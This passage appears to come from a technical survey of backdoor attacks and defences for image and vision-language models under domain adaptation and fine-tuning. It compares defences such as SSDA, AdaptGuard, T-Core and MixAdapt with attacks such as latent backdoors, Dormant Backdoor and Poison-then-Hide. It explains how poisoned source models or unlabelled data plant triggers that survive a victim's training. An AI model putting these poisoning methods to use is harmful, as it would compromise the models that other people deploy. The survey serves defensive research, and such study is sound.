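| Trigger and domain pair | ASR, SHOT | ASR, SSDA |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet, Amazon to SLR | 100% | 56.0% |
| WaNet, webcam to SLR | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| WaNet, product images to art | 100% | 39.8% |
| WaNet, Amazon to webcam | 100% | 37.0% |
| Blended, webcam to SLR | 100% | 31.7% |
| WaNet, SLR to webcam | 99.6% | 18.4% |
| WaNet, clip art to art | 98.9% | 14.3% |
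| WaNet, real photographs to art | 99.9% | 10.3% |

All eight have SLR, webcam or art images as the target, the smallest domains in their datasets. With Amazon images as the target, SSDA reduced the ASR for WaNet to below 4%. A small target set means fewer training steps, so the penalty has less time to shrink the weights. This fits the weight-decay explanation, although small sets may differ in other ways.

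Two other attacks on Office-Home, BppAttack and ISSBA, still had ASRs of 10% to 19%. SSDA also worked with four other network designs, with ASRs below 4% for BadNets and up to 15% for Blended.

The paper's conclusion that SSDA completely mitigates the threat is too strong, because the attack can still succeed on more than half of the images.

The accuracy results are better. SSDA rarely lowered accuracy by more than a few tenths of a percentage point, and it did no harm when the source model was clean. However, Office and Office-Home have no separate test images. If Ahmed and colleagues followed the usual practice of testing on the images used for adaptation, they tested the compressed model on images it had already trained on with the copy's labels. Matching the copy's accuracy on new images would be harder.

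### AdaptGuard: discard the source model's weights

SSDA tries to repair the source model, whereas AdaptGuard, which Sheng and colleagues propose, replaces it. AdaptGuard uses knowledge distillation to train a new student model on the source model's predictions for the target images. The student starts with public ImageNet weights and a random final layer. After training, the victim discards the source model and adapts the student with SHOT, NRC or another method.

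Distilling a teacher into a student can remove a backdoor because the student receives none of the attacker's weights and learns only how the teacher responds to clean images, not to the trigger. The FLIP experiments had already shown in 2023 that an ordinary backdoor barely passes from teacher to student.

The teacher makes many mistakes on target images, so the student should not copy it too faithfully. Sheng and colleagues keep a set of target probabilities P(x) for each image, which start as the teacher's predictions. Every few training steps, they mix in the student's own predictions f(x):

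P(x) ← 0.6·P(x) + 0.4·f(x).

If the teacher gives "kettle" a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.9, the new target is 0.66.

They also train the student on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to mislead it. The student minimises

L = ½ KL(P(x) ‖ f(x)) + ½ KL(P(x) ‖ f(x′)),

averaged over the target images. Here x′ is the adversarial version of x, and KL is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they are identical. This trains the student to give the same answer with and without the change. Calculating x′ normally requires the correct label, so Sheng and colleagues use a pseudo-label. They let the size of the change grow steadily from zero to 4 of 255 brightness levels, because strong adversarial examples would disrupt a student that has barely begun to learn.

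#### Results with SHOT

| Dataset and trigger | Clean accuracy, SHOT | Clean accuracy, AdaptGuard and SHOT | Under attack, SHOT | Under attack, AdaptGuard and SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, Blended | 88.4% | 85.8% | 16.8% | 61.5% |
| Office, SIG | 88.7% | 85.2% | 36.4% | 60.5% |
| Office-Home, Blended | 71.1% | 68.1% | 30.6% | 51.7% |
| Office-Home, SIG | 71.2% | 68.0% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| Office-Home, BadNets | 70.7% | 67.4% | 15.5% | 66.1% |
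| Office-Home, WaNet | 70.9% | 67.8% | 35.0% | 65.8% |
| DomainNet126, Blended | 66.3% | 63.1% | 38.7% | 50.2% |
| DomainNet126, SIG | 66.2% | 63.5% | 55.1% | 61.6% |

AdaptGuard lowers clean accuracy by about three percentage points. Against BadNets and WaNet, it brought accuracy on triggered images to within two points of clean accuracy and reduced the ASR to 2.3% and 2.6%, respectively, so little of either backdoor can have remained.

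The results for Blended are harder to interpret because accuracy on triggered Office images is still 24 points below clean accuracy. Part of the backdoor may remain, or the overlay may make objects harder to recognise. For SIG on Office, the trigger's stripes cannot fully explain the gap, because accuracy under attack was 60.5% when SHOT adapted the student and 81.5% when NRC did.

Sheng and colleagues also compared AdaptGuard with ANP, a defence that prunes sensitive neurons. Even when they gave ANP half of the clean source data, which a real victim would not have, accuracy under the Blended attack on Office was only 18.1%.

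A stronger competitor was SHOT with adversarial examples added to its training. On Office-Home, this raised accuracy to 49.7% under Blended and 62.1% under SIG, almost as high as with AdaptGuard. But on Office, it reached only 37.1% under Blended, and on DomainNet126 it lowered clean accuracy by about 12 points. AdaptGuard's main advantage over this simpler method is therefore its consistency.

#### Distillation does most of the work

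To see how much distillation achieved on its own, Sheng and colleagues removed the adversarial examples in three tests with the Blended trigger.

| Domain pair | Under attack, SHOT | With distillation only | With full AdaptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, art to product images | 43.4% | 56.7% | 58.3% |
| Office, Amazon to webcam | 4.1% | 56.7% | 61.6% |
| DomainNet126, paintings to real images | 54.5% | 64.4% | 61.1% |

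Distillation provided most of the improvement on the first two pairs, and on the third the adversarial examples slightly lowered accuracy under attack. They also lowered clean accuracy, from 88.7% to 84.0% on the Office pair. They helped mainly against universal perturbations, faint patterns that fool even models without backdoors, raising accuracy by 12 to 29 points on the three pairs. A victim who worries only about backdoors might do better without the adversarial examples, though three tests with one trigger are not much evidence.

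Distillation does not always work this well. In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) used it on backdoored feature extractors that had learned from unlabelled images. It reduced the ASR from 80.9% to 27.5% but lowered accuracy by about six points. They compared three starting points for the student. A copy of the poisoned network can inherit the backdoor, while an untrained network is safer but learns weaker features. A network first trained on a little clean data gave the best balance. AdaptGuard's ImageNet student has a similar advantage because it starts with useful features that the attacker did not supply.

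### Costs, assumptions and informed attackers

SSDA trains two models in sequence, so its training takes at most twice as long as ordinary adaptation. Saving the pseudo-labels uses about 1% more memory. AdaptGuard probably takes much longer, because it makes 50 passes through the target images before adaptation begins, and each adversarial example takes seven rounds of calculation. SHOT needs at most 15 passes and no adversarial examples. Sheng and colleagues do not report running times, but the extra work should be manageable for datasets of a few thousand images.

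The defences also require different kinds of access and trust. SSDA has to read and edit the source model's weights. AdaptGuard needs only the model's predictions, so the student can have a different design from the source model. However, the victim must have a pretrained student they trust, because a backdoor in the student's weights would defeat the defence. ImageNet weights are easy to obtain and suit photographs of everyday objects, but they may be a poorer starting point for medical scans.

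Both defences assume that the target images are clean. If some contained the trigger, SSDA's uncompressed copy would probably give them the attacker's label, and AdaptGuard's teacher would pass the same mistake to the student. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) shows that poisoned images can give a student a backdoor even when its teacher is clean.

Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who knows it, so their good results apply only to standard backdoors. This is a serious gap, because the source provider could prepare the model to evade a particular defence. *BackWeak* (2025) describes malicious teachers designed to pass their backdoors to students through distillation, so using a new student does not guarantee safety.

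### Starting from what is probably clean

Zhang and colleagues studied a related problem in which the victim has labels but cannot trust them. The victim downloads a pretrained feature extractor, collects a labelled dataset and trains a classifier on the extractor's features. The extractor, the dataset or both may be poisoned. The victim has no data known to be clean and lacks the computing power to retrain the whole network.

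The last restriction weakens several familiar defences. When the user trains only the final layers, poisoned images no longer form a separate group in the network's features. Activation clustering detected 72% of the images poisoned with BadNets but none of those poisoned with Blended, and the retrained models still had ASRs of 76% and 82%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore look for clean examples instead of poisoned ones. They argue that finding a few images that are almost certainly clean is easier than finding every poisoned one. Their method, T-Core, has four stages:

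1. From each class, choose the 1% of images that look most typical. Each must belong to the largest group in several layers of the network and keep many of the same neighbours from layer to layer.
2. Train the classifier on the remaining data while deliberately giving the chosen images wrong labels. This disrupts what it has learned about ordinary images more than what it has learned about the trigger, so the images it then gets most wrong are probably clean. Add them to the trusted set and repeat.
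3. Damage the network's performance on purpose, then find which channels help most to restore it on the trusted images. Keep about 90% of the channels and reset the rest.
4. Train the classifier and the reset channels on the trusted images, gradually adding more images until the set contains 90% of the data.

The first stage selected no poisoned images in 212 of 225 tests. The full method kept the ASR below 10% when the attacker poisoned only the extractor, only the dataset, or both with the same trigger.

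T-Core's effect on accuracy varied. With one backdoored extractor, accuracy on traffic signs rose from 81% to 91%, because T-Core retrains some of the extractor's channels as well as the classifier. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images, accuracy fell from 77% to 55%. The whole process took about 18 minutes for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

Unlike the two 2023 groups, Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the defence chooses its first images. This attacker designs a faint trigger that makes poisoned images look typical of the target class throughout the network.

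| Largest change to a pixel, of 255 levels | Poisoned images among those first chosen | ASR without T-Core | ASR with T-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 83.7% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 1 | 96.1% | 13.4% |
| 12 | 4 | 96.5% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 38 | 96.8% | 92.5% |

The defence works against weak versions of the trigger but fails abruptly once many poisoned images enter the set it treats as clean. A change of 16 levels is only about 6% of the brightness range, so the successful trigger may not be obvious to a person.

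T-Core needs a label for every image, so it does not solve the problem of SFDA. A victim without labels could use pseudo-labels from the source model, but that model is itself under suspicion, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this approach.

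## 2024 to 2025: poison in the unlabelled target data

SSDA and AdaptGuard protect against a malicious source model. *Can We Trust the Unlabeled Target Data?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studied the reverse case, in which the source model is clean and the attacker supplies some of the unlabelled images that the victim uses to adapt the model. The final version appeared at AAAI in April 2025 as *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*.

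This attacker has less control than a source provider. They cannot see the source model's weights, do not know which adaptation method the victim will use, and cannot falsify labels, because the target images have none. They can only add a trigger to images. They supply the whole target set in the easiest case and only the images of one class in the hardest. To decide which images to alter, they need either the true classes or the source model's predictions, which they might get by querying the model online.

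### How the victim's model supplies the label

Suppose the target images are drawings and the attacker's class is "alarm clock". The attacker adds a faint trigger only to the drawings of alarm clocks. The source model recognises most of these drawings, so SHOT gives them the pseudo-label "alarm clock" and trains on them. The training data now link the trigger to "alarm clock", just as they would if a dishonest annotator had written the labels.

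The result resembles a clean-label backdoor, which is hard to implant because, as Turner and colleagues described, the network has little need for the trigger. Sheng and colleagues add that a trained source model tends to ignore patterns irrelevant to its task, and that adaptation changes its weights less than training from scratch would.

The experiments covered two ways of choosing which images to poison. If the attacker knows the true classes, they poison every image of the target class. If they rely on the source model's predictions instead, they poison every image that the model assigns to the target class, plus half as many again from the images that came closest to being assigned to it.

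Choosing images by the source model's predictions can work better than choosing them by their true classes, even though the predictions are less accurate. Suppose there are 100 drawings of alarm clocks, and the source model recognises 60 of them but also mistakes ten other objects for clocks. An attacker who knows the true classes poisons all 100 clocks, but 40 of them start with a different pseudo-label and link the trigger to the wrong class. An attacker who uses the predictions poisons the 70 images that the model classifies as clocks, plus 35 that it almost classifies as clocks. Sheng and colleagues suggest that these 35 help because such images tend to move into the target class during adaptation and bring the trigger with them.

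Both triggers cover the whole image, because victims' random cropping and other changes during training could remove a small patch. The first, the Hello Kitty overlay from the Blended attack at a weight of 20%, requires no knowledge of the model. The second is a perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. To make it, the attacker queries the source model for labels, trains a substitute model on them, and searches for one pattern that pushes most images towards the target class.

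### Results with SHOT and NRC

The tests covered Office, Office-Home and a 40-class subset of DomainNet. Sheng and colleagues adapted each model on 80% of the target images and tested it on the other 20%. They did not use Office's SLR images as a target because that set has too few images to poison one class.

If all classes were equally common, poisoning one class would mean altering about 3.2% of the target images in Office, 1.5% in Office-Home and 2.5% in the DomainNet subset. Choosing the images by predictions would raise these rates by roughly half. The number of images is small, with only about 20 training images in an average class of the webcam set.

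The table gives the average ASR when the attacker chose images by the source model's predictions.

| Dataset and trigger | SHOT | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Office, Blended | 75.9% | 48.6% |
| Office, perturbation | 60.3% | 45.3% |
| Office-Home, Blended | 29.7% | 29.0% |
| Office-Home, perturbation | 23.4% | 22.3% |
| DomainNet subset, perturbation | 30.0% | 23.6% |

When the attack used true classes instead of predictions, the attack success rate for Blended on Office was 49.3% with SHOT and 50.6% with NRC, so using predictions clearly helped only against SHOT. The poison lowered clean accuracy by no more than about 0.8 percentage points on average.

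The abstract describes these success rates as high, which fits Office but not the other datasets. With SHOT on Office-Home, the Blended trigger had an ASR of 11% to 46%, depending on the domain pair. When Ahmed and colleagues planted the same kind of trigger, with a weight of 30%, in the source model, the ASR was at least 77% on nine of the 12 pairs. Other standard triggers did worse than Blended. Sheng and colleagues found them ineffective on most pairs, and even on pairs chosen because the attack worked well, the ASR was 35% for BadNets, 28% for SIG and 25% for a Jerry Mouse overlay. Sheng and colleagues concede in their conclusion that this route "remains challenging".

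Some of the measured success may not come from a backdoor. The 2024 paper does not report how often a model adapted on clean images assigns triggered images to the target class. This matters most for the perturbation, which the attacker designs to mislead models that have never seen it. On one pair, from art to product images, the ASR rose gradually during adaptation, so the models were probably learning the trigger from the poisoned images. Tracking the ASR during adaptation on clean target data as well would show how much they learned.

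With SHOT on Office-Home, the perturbation's three highest ASRs (42% to 59%) were all on clip art, the domain with the lowest clean accuracy after adaptation. Perhaps the trigger has more influence when a model's natural features are weak, though such a model may also be easier to mislead without any poison.

Some systems adapt continuously while in use, so anyone who submits images can influence them. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) tested such attacks, which use no trigger and aim to cause errors in general. When the attacker could not see other users' images, harming the predictions on those images was harder than earlier work had claimed, especially if the method averaged the model's weights over time. Two methods that train on their own predictions without filtering the inputs were easier to attack, which fits the idea that unchecked pseudo-labels are the weak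 point.

### MixAdapt and DiffAdapt

A victim without labels would struggle to find the poisoned images. The defence in the 2024 paper, MixAdapt, therefore spreads any trigger across images of all classes, so that it no longer predicts one class:

1. The source model gives every target image a pseudo-label.
2. Grad-CAM, the method that highlights the parts of an image supporting a label, produces a mask m for each image. The mask is close to 1 in the background and close to 0 on the object.
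3. Each image xi gives up some of its background and receives some from another image xj:

x̄i = (1 − ω·mi)·xi + ω·mj·xj.

4. SHOT, NRC or another method adapts the model on the mixed images.

The weight ω was 0.3 for Office-Home and DomainNet and 0.4 for Office. At 0.3, a pure background pixel keeps 70% of its own value and gains up to 30% of the other image's value. The victim calculates the masks only once, and the mixing needs no extra training, so the defence adds little computation.

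With SHOT on Office-Home, MixAdapt reduced the ASR from 29.7% to 9.9% for Blended and from 23.4% to 3.6% for the perturbation. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 and 1.2 points, respectively. On Office, the ASR for Blended fell from 75.9% to 35.5%, but it was still 53.6% when the model was adapted from SLR to webcam images.

The formula suggests why part of the backdoor survives. Each poisoned image passes a faint copy of its trigger to one other image per round but keeps most of the trigger, including the part that covers the object. The model therefore still trains on the strongest examples of the trigger on alarm clocks.

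To test whether the masks matter, Sheng and colleagues compared MixAdapt with MixUp, which blends whole images. These results are for NRC and the perturbation trigger.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no defence | ASR | Accuracy, MixUp | ASR | Accuracy, MixAdapt | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 86.2% | 45.3% | 80.1% | 31.0% | 83.3% | 20.2% |
| Office-Home | 69.7% | 22.3% | 61.7% | 11.3% | 66.8% | 8.3% |
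| DomainNet subset | 80.9% | 23.6% | 78.3% | 9.4% | 80.1% | 10.3% |

The masks mainly protect accuracy, since blending in other objects causes errors that the model has no labels to correct. A larger ω gives more security, and the experiments use a larger one for Office because it is easier to attack. A real victim would not know how easy their data are to attack and, as with SSDA's penalty, could not measure the effect of changing ω.

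The AAAI version proposes a different defence, DiffAdapt. Like MixAdapt, it can be added to existing adaptation methods. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* reports that DiffAdapt is effective across the benchmarks tested. The MixAdapt figures above do not measure DiffAdapt's performance.

### The same attack in semi-supervised learning

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023) had already planted backdoors through the unlabelled images. Their attacker knows the classification task and the learning algorithm but has no access to the labelled data or the model. The attacker adds a faint grid to images of the target class and puts them in the unlabelled set.

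The attack altered at most 0.2% of the training data, or 100 images for CIFAR-10. Across four datasets and five algorithms, the attack success rate exceeded 80% in 14 of 18 combinations and was between 50% and 57% in the other four. Lee, Kao and colleagues repeated the attack in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) and got more than 96% in three of those four, so the weaker results may reflect training details more than resistance to the attack.

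The attack works by the mechanism described above. Shejwalkar and colleagues tracked the pseudo-labels of poisoned images during training with FixMatch, a widely used algorithm, and found that the attack success rate rose as more of these images received the attacker's class. When they put triggers on images from other classes, the attack failed because the model saw the same trigger with many different labels and ignored it. Raising the amount of poison above roughly 0.4% also weakened the attack, because some poisoned images then received other labels and conflicted with the rest.

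These findings support the explanation of why wrong pseudo-labels hinder an attacker in domain adaptation, as well as the use of triggers that cover the whole image. But the 0.2% figure does not apply to domain adaptation.

The first is the true labels, which come from the same kind of images as the unlabelled data. They help the attacker, because the models reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and so eventually gave most poisoned images the label the attacker wanted. They also don't contradict the backdoor, because no labelled image contains the trigger. In domain adaptation, the only labels come from another domain, and the source model for art classified just 43.6% of clip art correctly.

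The semi-supervised models also learned from scratch over many thousands of steps, whereas SHOT briefly adjusts a model that already recognises the classes. The datasets differ in size too, and 0.2% of the Amazon images used for adaptation would be only four or five images. No experiment has separated these factors, for example by adapting the same source model with and without a few target labels.

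### Defences that true labels make possible

True labels also help a victim weaken a backdoor, but a victim of poisoned target data in SFDA has none. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 models on a small set of clean labelled images, which reduced the ASR to between 2% and 4% and lowered accuracy by at most about 1.3 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy significantly.

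Lee and colleagues' own defence, UPure, needs no extra labels. It disrupts the grid by adding noise to the fine detail of every unlabelled image before training. The ASR fell to zero in most tests, but was still 30% for one algorithm on CIFAR-10. A victim could treat target images the same way, but the broad shapes of a Hello Kitty overlay would probably remain.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, reduced the average ASR from 84.7% to 1.8% with three techniques. They blur the images slightly. Early in training, they replace pseudo-labels such as "horse" with negative ones such as "not a bird", because it is harder for the model to associate a trigger with the exclusion of every other class. Later they blend each unlabelled image with a labelled one, giving the labelled image the larger share.

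The last technique resembles MixAdapt, except that the victim can trust one of the two images. Wang and colleagues found that the first two techniques alone cut the ASR from 90% to 1% but lowered clean accuracy, which the blending was meant to recover. In source-free adaptation, the lack of trusted labels might therefore reduce the victim's accuracy more than its security. This is a guess, because their models also trained on labelled images from the start.

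## 2019 to 2026: backdoors in pretrained models, and where transfer breaks down

In source-free adaptation the victim has no labels, but more often victims download a model that someone else pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on a smaller labelled dataset of their own. Their classes usually differ from the original ones, so they replace the model's final layer. They may then train only the new layer, the last few layers or the whole network.

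Ordinary backdoors often fade during fine-tuning. The traffic-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues survived retraining on Swedish signs, but that test left all the convolutional layers unchanged. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, concludes that fine-tuning the whole network virtually eliminates such a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports on models trained on German traffic signs and then fine-tuned on Belgian ones. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly, a handcrafted one disappeared after one pass through the data, and only a backdoor built into the network's architecture remained.

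A backdoor can also fail to survive when most of the network stays fixed. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) describes a backdoored model for handwritten digits with an ASR of 100%. Retraining only its final layer on clean data reduced the ASR to 57% on the same digits, 0.25% on a larger set of handwritten characters and 3.2% on pictures of clothing. A new final layer trained on clean data won't necessarily connect the trigger's features with the attacker's class, so the attacker has to tie the trigger to features that the victim's own training will connect with that class.

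### Latent backdoors: a trigger for a class that does not exist yet

In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed an attack they called a latent backdoor. Suppose an attacker expects a company to adapt a public model that recognises celebrities so that it recognises employees instead. The attacker wants the adapted model to identify anyone who shows the trigger as one particular employee, whom the public model cannot recognise.

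The attacker collects photographs of that employee and chooses an internal layer of the network. Let F(x) be the features of image x at that layer. The attacker searches for a small square pattern that gives any face features similar to the employee's, then trains the network to minimise

classification error + λ·‖F(x with trigger) − φ‖²,

where φ is the average of the employee's features and λ sets the balance. Before releasing the model, the attacker restores the original final layer, which has no output for the employee.

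The company then fine-tunes the last layers on photographs of its staff, and those layers learn to label features near φ as this employee. A stranger with the trigger produces nearly the same features, so the model identifies the stranger as the employee. The company has completed the backdoor without using an image that contains the trigger. If the two sets of features were identical, training the last layers could not separate them, because identical inputs to those layers give identical outputs.

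The attack works only if the victim's model includes the target class and the victim leaves unchanged every layer up to the one where the attacker planted the backdoor. The attacker has to guess both, but can influence the second by publishing instructions with the model. Yao and colleagues note that tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended training only the last layer, so such advice would look normal.

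The experiments covered four changes of task. The attacker had 45 to 50 images of the target class, except in the iris task, where there were three. In a harder version, the attacker had only one image.

| Original task and victim's task | ASR, several target images | ASR, one target image | Accuracy, backdoored original | Accuracy, clean original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 to digits 5–9 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
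| German to US traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces to faces of other people | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Faces to irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The face model lost 5.6 percentage points of accuracy, which a careful victim might notice, although Yao and colleagues call the accuracies comparable. The iris result also involves a smaller domain shift than it seems to. The attacker had already retrained the face model on iris images from 480 people, so the backdoor never had to carry over from faces to eyes.

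In more realistic tests, the attacker's pictures came from a different source than the victim's. The ASR was still 100% with phone photographs of stop signs, and it was 90.8% with irises cropped from headshots found online. An attacker who is unsure which class the victim will add can plant several backdoors at once, but the ASR fell to about 60% with nine politicians as targets.

The attack works only if the layers carrying the backdoor stay frozen. In a 16-layer face model with the backdoor at layer 14, the attack success rate fell to 0% as soon as the victim fine-tuned any earlier layer. Fine-tuning more layers is a defence, but Yao and colleagues point out that it reduces accuracy when the victim has little data. Later attackers therefore looked for backdoors that survive fine-tuning of the whole network.

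### Simulating the victim's training

In two attacks published in 2026, the attacker simulates the victim's fine-tuning without seeing the victim's data. The attacker fine-tunes the model on other data, observes how the weights change, and designs a backdoor to work after a similar change. Both attacks also train the released model to ignore the trigger, so the backdoor becomes active only after the victim fine-tunes the model.

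#### Dormant Backdoor

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, build the rehearsal into every step of the attack. Starting from the weights θ0 that the attacker plans to release, they simulate k steps of ordinary training on public images:

θi = θi−1 − α·∇L(θi−1),

where L is the classification error and α the size of each step. They then test the simulated weights θk. The attacker wants θk to give triggered images the target class and clean images their correct class, and adjusts both θ0 and the trigger to bring this about. Because θk depends on θ0 through a chain of known calculations, the attacker can work out how a change to the released weights would affect the model after fine-tuning.

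The public images come from ImageNet. Li and colleagues argue that these are enough because most users fine-tune in similar ways, and because a concept such as "dog" has similar features across datasets. They tested the attack on CLIP. The victim fine-tuned the model on 16 labelled images per class using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

When the attacker had only ImageNet data, the ASR after fine-tuning was above 99% on all five of the victim's datasets, which cover everyday objects, pets, flowers, food and scenes. BadNets had an ASR of 4% to 64%. Accuracy on clean images was at most 1.8 points below that of a clean model.

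Li and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning method, optimiser, learning rate and network size. The attack success rate never fell below 94%, and it was 96.5% when the victim updated every weight. But the default result in this series matches that of a different experiment, in which the attacker had half of the classes in the victim's dataset, Caltech101. The 96.5% therefore seems to come from an attacker who knew much more about the victim's images.

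In the same setting, the simulation may contribute little to the backdoor's survival. The attack success rate after fine-tuning was 94.3% without the simulation and 99.5% with the full method. LoRA on a few images per class may change the model too little to remove a backdoor planted with even a little care.

The attacker needs a target class that the victim will use, so the paper's claim that the attack requires no knowledge of the victim's task is too strong. The experiments used the first class of each of the victim's datasets as the target. All five datasets consist of ordinary photographs, like ImageNet, so the results are little evidence of how the attack would perform on X-rays or satellite images.

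#### Poison-then-Hide

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) assumes less about what transfers. The attacker must anticipate the kind of task and the target class, and collect a small labelled dataset for it. To attack a future pneumonia detector, for example, the attacker would gather public chest X-rays. The victim then fine-tunes the whole network on different images.

The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of a clean model on the collected data. These copies stand in for the victim's model, and the attacker searches for one faint pattern, the trigger, that makes all of them choose the target class. The attacker then trains the model they will release on clean images with correct labels and triggered images with the target label. The triggered images make up 5% of the task data.

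Both parts of this training seem to matter. When Jin and colleagues used random noise or a wave pattern as the trigger, fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor. Versions of the model that had learned the clean task better before release also tended to keep a higher ASR after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. They attribute this to the backdoor using the same features as the task, which the victim's training is then less likely to overwrite.

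The rehearsal has to be reasonably faithful. A single stand-in model gave unreliable results, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at about five. On photographs of house numbers (SVHN), a mixed set of five gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 51%, compared with 26% for stand-ins trained for only 250 steps.

The table compares the ASR after full fine-tuning with the ASR of earlier attacks. In these tests, the attacker's and victim's images come from the same dataset. RESISC contains overhead images of land, and Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with or without a tumour.

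| Victim's task and network | Poison-then-Hide | Best earlier targeted attack | Latent backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 54.1% | 53.8% | Not reported |
| RESISC, ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| RESISC, CLIP | 60.4% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 97.4% | 50.7% |
| Camelyon17, CLIP | 73.3% | 59.9% | 49.4% |

The advantage is clear on RESISC, but an older attack did about equally well on SVHN and on Camelyon17 with ResNet-50. The attack success rates on Camelyon17 are also inflated because they include images already in the target class. Camelyon17 has only two classes, so a trigger that has no effect scores about 50%, as the latent backdoor does here.

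Jin and colleagues therefore also report a stricter flip rate, the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class only when the trigger is present.

### Moderate shifts, and a collapse on handwritten digits

Jin and colleagues tested whether the backdoor survives a change in the images by keeping the task the same and changing the source of the images. For Camelyon17, the victim fine-tuned on images from three hospitals, and they tested the model on images from a fourth, which tend to be darker. For images of land, the attacker used RESISC and the victim used UC Merced, which has brighter images and different scenes. Both datasets include the target class, "parking lot".

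| Network | Flip rate, new hospital | Flip rate, UC Merced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.8% | 87.5% |
| DINOv2 | 40.5% | 39.7% |

With CLIP, the flip rate on UC Merced was 48.9%, which is substantial after updating the whole network. The best earlier targeted attack reached only 17.9% on UC Merced with ResNet-50. The margin was smaller on data from the new hospital, and for CLIP it was not statistically significant.

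Adding random noise to the UC Merced images lowered the ASR faster than it lowered the model's accuracy. At a moderate noise level, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 74.1%, while the ASR fell from 93.9% to 36.3%. At the highest level, the ASR was 4%, but the model classified only half of the images correctly.

#### From house numbers to handwriting

The attack failed under a larger shift, from SVHN to the handwritten digits of MNIST, even though the ten classes stayed the same. The attacker used SVHN images and chose "2" as the target. Jin and colleagues then tested five independently prepared models in three situations.

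| Victim fine-tunes on | Test images | Clean accuracy | Classified as "2", no trigger | Classified as "2", with trigger | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SVHN | 97.4% | 15.8% | 54.1% | 45.22% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 89.2% | 10.5% | 11.6% | 1.07% |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.4% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 0.04% |

The middle row is the most informative because it tests the same fine-tuned models as the row above it, so the victim's training cannot have erased the backdoor between the two tests. The models still recognise most handwritten digits, but the trigger no longer affects their predictions. When the victim fine-tunes on MNIST instead, training may also have erased the backdoor from the weights, but the bottom row is not evidence of this, because the trigger would probably fail on MNIST images anyway.

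One likely reason is that the trigger is faint, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker also designed it to mislead models on street photographs, and such a pattern may have little influence on images of bold white strokes on a black background. The result covers one network, one target digit and one pair of datasets, so it is better evidence of a limit of this attack than of a general rule.

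#### When the victim has the same images

The backdoor can also disappear without any change of domain. On RESISC, Jin and colleagues varied how many of the attacker's 919 poisoned images appeared in the victim's data as clean copies with correct labels. The ASR was 99.7% with none of them, 7.2% with three quarters, and 0% with all.

At both a quarter and a half, the average was between 47% and 50%, but the uncertainty was almost as large as the average. The attack probably succeeded almost completely in some of the five runs and failed in others.

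The faintness of the trigger may also explain this. A poisoned image and its clean copy look almost the same to the network, so training on the copy with the right label contradicts what the attacker taught. A victim cannot use this defence deliberately without knowing which images the attacker used, but it could happen by accident if both use the same public dataset.

This does not always happen. In the SVHN test above, the victim's data also included the images the attacker had used for poisoning, and the trigger still worked. Those images were a tiny part of the SVHN training pool of about 600,000, so their correct labels may have had little effect.

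Another possible explanation is that the trigger works partly without the backdoor. The attacker designs it to mislead models fine-tuned from a clean original, so it might partly mislead the model of a victim who had downloaded a clean one. On SVHN, the ASR rose only from 55.5% to 62.3% when the attacker poisoned 20% of the task data instead of 1%. Adding the trigger to the images of a victim with a clean download would measure this effect, but the main results only compare attacks with each other. On RESISC, the backdoor clearly does depend on the poisoned training, since giving the poisoned images correct labels removed it.

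#### Attempts at repair

Ordinary repairs worked only temporarily. Jin and colleagues pruned inactive neurons from a fine-tuned RESISC model, which cut the ASR from 87% to 20% but also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further fine-tuning on clean images restored the accuracy but raised the ASR to 48%. CLIP-Inspector, a specialised method for CLIP models, reconstructs a trigger and uses it to repair the model. It lowered the ASR to 2.2%, with an accuracy of 95.1%.

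### Changed images, questions and answers

Models that take both images and text can undergo several kinds of domain shift. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares them by testing ten existing attacks on OpenFlamingo, a model that answers questions about images. The attacker supplies some of the fine-tuning examples to make the model mention a banana whenever the trigger is present.

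Unlike in the attacks above, nobody retrains the model after it learns the trigger. The attacker's examples also come from a different domain than the user's images, so the study measures whether a trigger learned on one kind of data works on another, not whether a backdoor survives further training.

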